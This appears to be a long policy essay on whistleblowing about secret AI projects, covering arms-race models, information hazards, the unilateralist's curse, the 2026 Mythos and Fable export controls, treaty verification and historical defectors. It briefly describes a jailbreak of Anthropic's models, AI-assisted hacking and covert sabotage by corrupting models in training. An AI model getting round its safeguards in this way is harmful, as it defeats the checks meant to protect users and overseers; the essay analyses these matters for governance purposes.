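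When an insider reveals a secret AI model, developers who knew only their own capabilities usually learn about one competitor's, not everyone's. The formal model doesn't cover that case, but it does support the worry of Charnock and colleagues that news of a developer's internal work could make its competitors speed up, particularly if they were close behind.

### Races that depend partly on luck

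Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, got a different answer by changing one assumption, so that the weaker state can win by luck. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. A state that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting its safety effort wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the older model.

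In one plotted example, capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are level will cut corners if doing so will probably win the race. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little, and both quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capability adjust much more slowly. Public knowledge also lets a state that is far behind see that it has little hope of winning, so it has less reason to gamble.

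Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast how long a bomb would take, and the United States sharply increased its spending.

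Two historical cases suggest that the content of a disclosure matters as much as its timing. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. The United States, which hadn't been hurrying, launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

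Secrecy can also frighten a rival into racing. In the late 1950s Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated privately that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, while they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. This is less certain than they suggest, because the United States knew the truth by 1961 and still expanded its force to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. A better example is Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

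An insider who reveals that a feared project is going badly may therefore calm a race. The most dangerous news is that a developer is slightly ahead at a stage when extra effort reliably brings progress. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against assuming that AI had reached that stage, citing a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every job by 2060. AI has since advanced much faster than the survey implied, which weakens the warning.

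Frontier developers release models often and test each other's products, so they already know roughly where their rivals stand. From a leak, they learn only how far a company's unreleased work is ahead of its released products. If that gap is a few months of progress, the leak probably adds little pressure to race. The pressure could be much greater if the hidden project belonged to a government, whose rivals might consider sabotage.

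The race models also assume that capabilities are fixed, so in them a leak changes what teams know about each other but not how good they are. But a leak of technical detail could help the weaker team catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a state that is behind often waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. This happens when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind isn't very capable. Helping such a state catch up would remove its reason to wait.

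### Reporting that a capability exists and explaining how it works

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a well-prepared team might need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something people could already have found, which can help an enemy who would otherwise have to search through countless ways to do harm for the best ones.

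Suppose an insider tells a newspaper that a developer has a model able to break into well-defended networks. If she includes a list of the software flaws the model found, she creates a data hazard, since attackers could use the list the same day. If she leaves the list out, other developers still learn from the story that such a model is possible, and criminals learn that it may be worth using their own models to attack networks.

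Revealing only that a capability exists is likely to be less dangerous for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. In 1939 many physicists doubted that a bomb was feasible, while the leading AI companies already expect their models to become better at hacking and are working on it. From the disclosure, they would learn mainly that a competitor had got there sooner. Details of how the developer trained the model would be much more useful to them.

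In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. Only four governments probably knew it at the time, and all had chosen to keep it secret, according to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The staff accepted that publishing might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, because they thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy out of public debate. But the public could have debated nuclear policy without knowing the mechanism. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case, because OpenAI's employees were worried about the secret design itself.

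Trying to enforce silence has risks as well. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If a developer sued an employee over a vague claim about a hidden model, competitors might conclude that the claim was true and that the model was important.

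### The most optimistic insider decides for everyone

Suppose ten employees know about a hidden model, and each honestly tries to judge whether telling the press would do more good than harm. They will disagree, and any one of them can reveal the model by calling a reporter. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each person acts on their own judgement, such groups will disclose too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

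In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. Suppose a disclosure would do 1 unit of harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each insider then has a 16% chance of making an error greater than 1 and wrongly concluding that the disclosure is beneficial. Even if no insider is selfish, careless or biased towards speaking, the chance that at least one of N insiders makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ. That is about 50% for four insiders and 82% for ten.

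The simplest remedy is for people to disclose only when they estimate that the net benefit is well above zero. If good and bad disclosures are equally common, and the typical stakes are as large as the typical error in estimating them, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of four should act only if they estimate a net benefit greater than 1 unit. In the example above, this rule cuts the chance of the harmful disclosure from 50% to 9%. A disclosure that would do 1 unit of good would still happen 94% of the time.

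Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, taking a vote, or deferring to an existing law or institution. The first two are hard for insiders, because asking colleagues whether to leak something tells them who the leaker is. An insider could instead imagine how colleagues would vote. But this test would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, because most people with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this might seem undesirable, and suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the stronger objection that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good, while many of Ellsberg's colleagues had been involved in what the papers revealed. Employees whose shares would lose value after a disclosure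 are not impartial judges of it either.

The same essay argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a rule against it would only slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that where such pressures are strong, the curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of disclosure.

To add fear to their model, suppose each insider expects to lose something worth 2 units by speaking, and so speaks only if the estimated public benefit is greater than 2. The table compares these insiders with insiders who have nothing to lose. The harmful disclosure does 1 unit of harm, and the useful one does 1 unit of good.

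| Insiders who know | Harmful disclosure, nothing to lose | Useful disclosure, nothing to lose | Harmful disclosure, with fear | Useful disclosure, with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99% | 0.7% | 58% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% | 1.3% | 82% |

Fear this strong nearly eliminates the harmful disclosure, but when only one person knows, it also prevents the useful one 84% of the time. Insiders who wait for others to speak also make the useful disclosure less likely. If ten frightened insiders each have a 16% chance of making it, the chance that at least one does is 82%. If each were half as likely to speak because nine others could, that chance would fall to about 57%.

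The curse is therefore a bigger worry when many people know a secret and can leak it with little effort or risk, for instance by messaging a reporter anonymously. Fear is a bigger worry when only a few identifiable people know, which is common with hidden AI activity. In both cases, the figures overstate how much the number of people matters, because they were calculated as if everyone's errors were independent. Ten colleagues who read the same misleading test report will tend to make the same mistake.

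In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong argues that institutions often limit the damage. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects and should pass it on, because later trials will catch the problems. An insider who tells a competent regulator can rely on a similar check, since the regulator can investigate before anything becomes public. A newspaper can check whether the story is true, but it may be less able to judge how rivals will react. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and lists future AI as an example of all three.

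### Anthropic's briefing and the June export controls

Governments can also overreact to a warning, and Anthropic's dealings with the Trump administration in 2026 are the best recent example of how that might happen. No whistleblower was involved, but officials could respond the same way to an insider's report.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited its use to select customers, because the model could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company also published a system card, briefed the government and worked with other companies to patch the flaws. This handled an information hazard carefully, since the public learned what the model could do and the companies that needed the details got them. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump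 admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported the company's confirmation of the briefing on 16 April.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after their dispute over military use of its models, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. CP24 (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked enforcement of that instruction in March. The disclosure seems to have helped Anthropic at first. By mid-April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos within the government, although efforts to blacklist the company were still under way (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

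In May, reports emerged that the White House was drafting an executive order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) attributes this to officials' growing anxiety about national security, which Anthropic's briefing had "sharpened". That makes the briefing a cause of the draft order, but only one of several. The draft let companies give the government access up to 90 days before release. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May. According to PBS, he told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, so fear of losing a race was already weakening the response to the warning.

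The order Trump signed in early June shortened the period to 30 days and told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models could do. Within two weeks, and probably before that process was ready, the administration had to decide how dangerous a particular flaw was.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could "jailbreak" Anthropic's most powerful models, meaning get round their safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to withdraw the models voluntarily. The next day the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone,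 hundreds of millions of people in all, many of them American.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If this account is right, the government's directive was far out of proportion to the danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

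Officials gave Axios a different account in *They screwed us* (2026). They said Anthropic had known that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, and that it had failed to "honor" the new executive order, although the order was voluntary. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. Some weeks earlier, officials had also threatened export controls after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and personality clashes had led the government to use a blunt measure instead of a precise one.

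At first, White House officials said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass their safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had blocked the jailbreak that prompted the restrictions and begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for judging how severe jailbreaks are. Those standards might prevent a similar shutdown, but writing them didn't require taking the models away for nearly three weeks.

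Lau and Frame connect the April briefing to the drafting of the June order, and unnamed officials connect that order to the export controls by complaining that Anthropic had not honoured it. Amazon's warning, which Axios and Lau and colleagues both report, is the best-supported immediate cause of the controls. None of these sources shows that the April briefing caused the controls, which may well have happened without it. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) discusses the controls in the context of the company's feud with the Pentagon, though a White House official told Axios that the two were unrelated.

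The controls also had effects beyond Anthropic. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued the government, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers, and OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned to do so. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Companies facing such requirements can't predict what will happen if they tell officials about a dangerous capability, which gives them a reason to say less.

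## Revealing secret government AI projects

When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it was acting against a domestic company, and the two settled the matter in under three weeks. Revealing a secret government project is more dangerous because the reaction comes from rival governments, which have no legal power over the project but can use espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes. No insider is publicly known to have exposed a hidden state effort to build frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from proposals for AI treaties, secret weapons programmes and arguments about what a rival would do.

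### Six ways to check a treaty

Suppose the United States and China agreed to test powerful models for weapons risks before releasing them widely. Neither would trust the other to comply without a way to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a state does with thousands of AI chips over several months. Three use equipment, such as security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Any one of the six, fully built, could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheating state would have to defeat them all.

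The data taps and sensors aren't ready. The taps may require companies to redesign hardware, and the sensors could mean making and installing millions of devices. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible in less than a year. That timeline is believable for setting up offices and phone lines but optimistic for changing the law, since governments would have to let people with state secrets talk to foreigners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include protection for whistleblowers.

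Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of the 287 had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. Both figures would be lower if colleagues tended to stay silent together.

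### How an employee could reach an inspector

A state that is hiding something can film its engineers at their desks and plant spyware on their computers, so neither encrypted email nor Tor, a network that conceals who is talking to whom, would protect them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors meet employees in person. The inspectors would run a secure office near the developer's, and the treaty would require the state to send relevant employees there regularly.

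Every visit would last the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, whether an engineer reported a hidden training run or had nothing to say. The state couldn't tell from the street who had talked, much as routine inspections can hide the source of a tip.

Many employees wouldn't realise that their state was cheating, because they wouldn't know what it had told the inspectors. An engineer might have spent March training a language model on 8,000 chips that her government had declared were being used for weather forecasting. She could catch this if she saw the declarations. The state would load them onto an office computer, and she would read the ones about her own work and say whether they were true. Officials from both sides would supervise, but couldn't see her screen. The inspectors could take away only a hash of the file, to confirm that the state had declared the same thing elsewhere.

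The two sides would agree in advance what an employee may disclose. She could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but she could not hand over models, data or code. They would also agree on what inspectors may ask, so she could tell her own government if an inspector pressed her for trade secrets. But a government entitled to hear such complaints would have an excuse to question everyone after each visit. The equal visits help here too, because she can say that nothing happened and nobody can prove otherwise.

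### How a state could block it

The simplest way for a state to defeat the visits is to leave people who know the secret off the list or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look at publication records and social media, test whether visitors know what their jobs require, and check whether each role has a normal number of people. Each impostor also becomes another person who could reveal the deception.

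A state could instead limit the violation to a few people it has vetted and monitors. Baker and colleagues accept that enough secrecy and loyalty might defeat the programme, and they don't claim that rewards or asylum would overcome them. Asylum also does little for an engineer whose parents and children remain in the country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty discussed below, therefore extends protection to families.

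AI could make small teams more common by doing the engineering. People would still run the organisation and build and maintain the data centres, but fewer would understand what the machines were for. Baker and colleagues' paper suggests requiring AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and they could reveal it. The requirement would also reverse Anthropic's current policy that Claude should not report misconduct to outsiders.

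### What insiders know that satellites miss

Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be reliably found by satellite because they draw 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Researchers have also used chip sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million could still be unaccounted for.

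Research is even harder to see from outside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small, and informally ranks whistleblowers first among ways to uncover covert projects.

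| What the state hides | What chip and data-centre monitoring shows | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| A site with 100,000 chips | Its cooling equipment and power use, unless the state disguises them | Builders, suppliers, power company staff |
| A site with 100 chips | Almost nothing | The few people who run it |
| Research into better training methods | Almost nothing, until someone tests the method at scale | The researchers and their managers |
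| The real purpose of a declared data centre | The purpose, if the chip-level devices work | Engineers who ran the work |
| Tampering with the monitoring devices | Nothing, if the tampering succeeds | Hardware specialists, technicians, chip-factory staff |

Insiders matter most at small sites, where equipment detects the least, but those sites also have few insiders. If three researchers are working on eight chips and each has a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is about 3%. An insider is more likely to expose a large project that the state has disguised, or a lie about a site that inspectors already know about.

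### From a tip to an inspection

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give whistleblowers more protection than any existing arms agreement does. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Its protections cover employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as their families. Governments would have to offer them asylum and travel documents, and retaliating against a whistleblower would violate the treaty. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no protection for informants. The draft omits cash rewards on the grounds that governments might see them as paying citizens to defect.

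A credible tip could lead to a "challenge inspection", which would require the accused country to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own site, though doing so would look suspicious. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request challenge inspections that no state can refuse, but Scher points out that none has ever done so.

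The draft has a more dangerous flaw for sources, because it requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities but also to pass all the information it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese site, the Chinese government would receive the report, and the details could identify her even without her name. The drafters could fix this by letting the technical body withhold a tip from the government accused in it.

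### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons, 1986

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly took nearly 60 photographs. In 1986, after leaving the job, he told The Sunday Times that an underground plant there was producing plutonium for bombs. The newspaper brought him to London, and nuclear scientists questioned him and studied the pictures. His figures implied that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, several times more than most outsiders had assumed.

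The newspaper also asked the Israeli embassy for comment. On 30 September, five days before the story appeared, an Israeli agent posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A closed court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

Israel neither confirmed nor denied Vanunu's story. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to follow up his claims. It opened no sites to them, and its allies did not force it to. The public learned something important and true, but almost nothing changed except Vanunu's life. The disclosure doesn't seem to have set off an arms race either, probably because Israel's neighbours already believed it had the bomb.

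### Vladimir Pasechnik and Soviet biological weapons, 1989

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a laboratory in Leningrad for Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug research network. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a huge secret weapons programme and that its scientists were working on plague that antibiotics could not treat. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors.

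British and American officials compared Pasechnik's account with what they already suspected, then raised it privately with the Soviet leadership. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four of the sites. The Soviets had cleaned up beforehand and evaded questions, but the experts still saw equipment that was hard to explain as drug research. In 1992 Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

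The collapse of the Soviet Union probably did more than Pasechnik to end the programme, and Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories. But without him, the two governments would have had much less to ask about. He lived safely in Britain until his death in 2001. The private approach also let Soviet leaders make concessions without public humiliation, but it meant that the public, including people living near the laboratories, heard about the danger much later.

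### Iran's enrichment site at Natanz, 2002

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, said at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group credited sources inside the country. Others suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information, so there may have been no whistleblower. American intelligence reportedly knew of the site already.

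The group correctly identified the site but mistakenly said it was for making reactor fuel. In December independent analysts used commercial satellite pictures to identify it as a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can also produce material for bombs. In February 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited and found about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant because it had brought no nuclear material there. The inspectors later found older experiments that Iran should have declared.

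Iran suspended enrichment after talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006. The notes to the draft treaty list what followed: UN sanctions, the Stuxnet computer attack that destroyed many centrifuges in 2010, a 2015 deal limiting the programme, and Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025. The disclosure is not to blame for all of this, because a finished plant would probably have alarmed the same governments later. It gave them several years to negotiate before the plant could produce much, but those negotiations did not prevent the strikes.

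### "Curveball" and the Iraq war, 2003

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the United States but did not let American officers question him properly, and some of their own officials doubted him. Another source seemed to support his story, but American intelligence had already exposed that source as a fabricator.

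In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented al-Janabi's claims to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. Within days, UN inspectors visited the place where al-Janabi said the trucks had operated and found no sign of them. The United States invaded Iraq in March. Investigators later searched the country and found no mobile weapons laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted to The Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

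President George W. Bush's administration had other reasons for war and might well have invaded without him, but his claims made its public case more vivid and persuasive. He said he had first-hand knowledge, and his story was specific enough for inspectors to check. They did, but the result made no difference because the decision to invade was nearly final.

### How exposure could lead to sabotage

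*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends an argument that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made earlier that year with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could give the first country to build it a lasting advantage over all others. If that country lost control of it, the others would be in danger too. In their view, no superpower would accept these risks, so states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

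Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that her government has a hidden superintelligence project several months ahead of everyone else. A rival government first orders its spies to find out whether this is true. The exposed government expects that, so it tightens security and perhaps moves the work, which makes the project harder to observe just when the rival most wants information about it. The rival may then demand an explanation or impose sanctions.

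A rival government that gets no convincing answer about the exposed project may try covert sabotage, such as corrupting the model during training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The exposed government can retaliate at any point. Iran's nuclear programme faced much of this escalation over 23 years. Governments that believed a decisive lead in AI was months away would feel they had far less time.

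The draft treaty could even make sabotage lawful. It lets a member use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware on "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, normally after trying milder measures. The other members promise not to retaliate if the attack is proportionate. The council reviews each attack, but an emergency strike could come before any review. A false source like Curveball could do great damage under such a rule unless the treaty specified who decides whether evidence is credible.

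### Doubts about detection and thresholds

The main objection to MAIM is that governments can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easy to count but may be a poor measure of how good the AI is. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching China's AI industry closely. A breakthrough could also arrive too fast for anyone to notice and respond. The spying needed to keep watch could itself cause a crisis, particularly because the country doing it can use the stolen information to catch up.

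Nobody has defined which activity would justify sabotage. An American official might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. Each side might also fear that the other was about to attack and decide to attack first.

A government might attack a rival on little evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it puts the chance that the rival has a secret superintelligence project at 5%, and then an informant reports one. If such a report is 80% likely when there is a project and 10% likely when there isn't, the chance rises to about 30%, so the report is still probably false. But if the government thinks losing the race would be four times as bad as the conflict a strike would cause, it will strike whenever the chance is above 25%. A second, independent informant would raise the chance to 77%. If inspectors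 with a 90% chance of finding a real project searched after the first report and found nothing, it would fall to 4%. Inspecting before anyone acts therefore matters more than the informant's sincerity, provided the government waits for the result and believes it, as the United States did not before invading Iraq in 2003.

Better security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to their critics that states will feel the urge to sabotage anyway, so it is sensible to steer that urge into a stable form of deterrence. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments would stay calm, but it doesn't help governments tell a false alarm from a true one.

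Other analysts want to reduce the need to strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. If a country believes it could survive a rival's temporary lead, it can spend a month checking a whistleblower's story before acting.

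### When exposure keeps the peace

A leader deciding whether to start a secret project has to consider whether someone on the team will talk. Beri and Baker argue that an international whistleblower programme would make cheating on an AI agreement less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. This benefit is easy to overlook because a project that never starts leaves no case to study. But the threat of exposure deters only if exposure has consequences, and Israel faced few after Mordechai Vanunu revealed its nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

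Exposure can also correct false fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing, and insiders can provide some of that information. Under the scheme of regular visits, a lack of reports is also evidence that there is no secret project. If 287 relevant employees have visited the inspectors' office, each with a 1% chance of reporting a real violation, and none has reported anything, the government that put the chance of a secret project at 30% would lower its estimate to about 2%. This calculation fails if the state has kept employees who know about a secret project away from the inspectors.

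A government also has to be willing to hear good news. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American leaders cited his defection as proof that Iraq had hidden its programmes but left out his statement that the weapons were gone. They could reasonably have doubted him, since he had reason to protect Iraq's reputation or his own. But they were less sceptical of Curveball, whose story suited them better.

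### What people with security clearances may say

In the United States, an employee on a classified AI project can lawfully report a problem, but only to a few people. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence, and the concern can then go to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress considered such a route because fear of reprisals may have been keeping serious problems from those committees. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), these employees are not authorized to report to other members of Congress. Members of the armed forces have separate protection when they give information to members of Congress.

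A 2019 dispute showed how an agency could interrupt this route. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022).

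ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, says in *What Should I Report?* that employees can report lawbreaking and "clear risks or dangers", but not disagreements over policy. An analyst who knew an agency had lied to Congress about an AI model would have a clear case. An engineer who thought a lawful project was moving recklessly fast might hear that this was a policy question, and would do better to report a particular failed safety test. The watchdog group POGO, in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, objects that employees must alert their agency before they go to Congress, and that no independent body enforces the protections.

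Telling anyone else can mean prison. The US Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, and courts have not accepted public interest as a defence. Reality Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news site. Giving defence secrets to a foreign government can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, death. China also allows the death penalty for the gravest cases of passing state secrets abroad.

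These laws could apply to people who never agreed to keep a government secret. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The draft treaty cites this as a precedent for controlling AI research. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer at a frontier developer could commit a crime by describing her own work to a reporter.

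The same laws would restrict the proposed visits to inspectors. An American with a clearance who told a Chinese inspector about a hidden training run would risk an espionage charge, even if the treaty explicitly allowed it. Each country would have to change its secrecy law before the first visit, and could use the agreed list of questions to define exactly which answers are legal.
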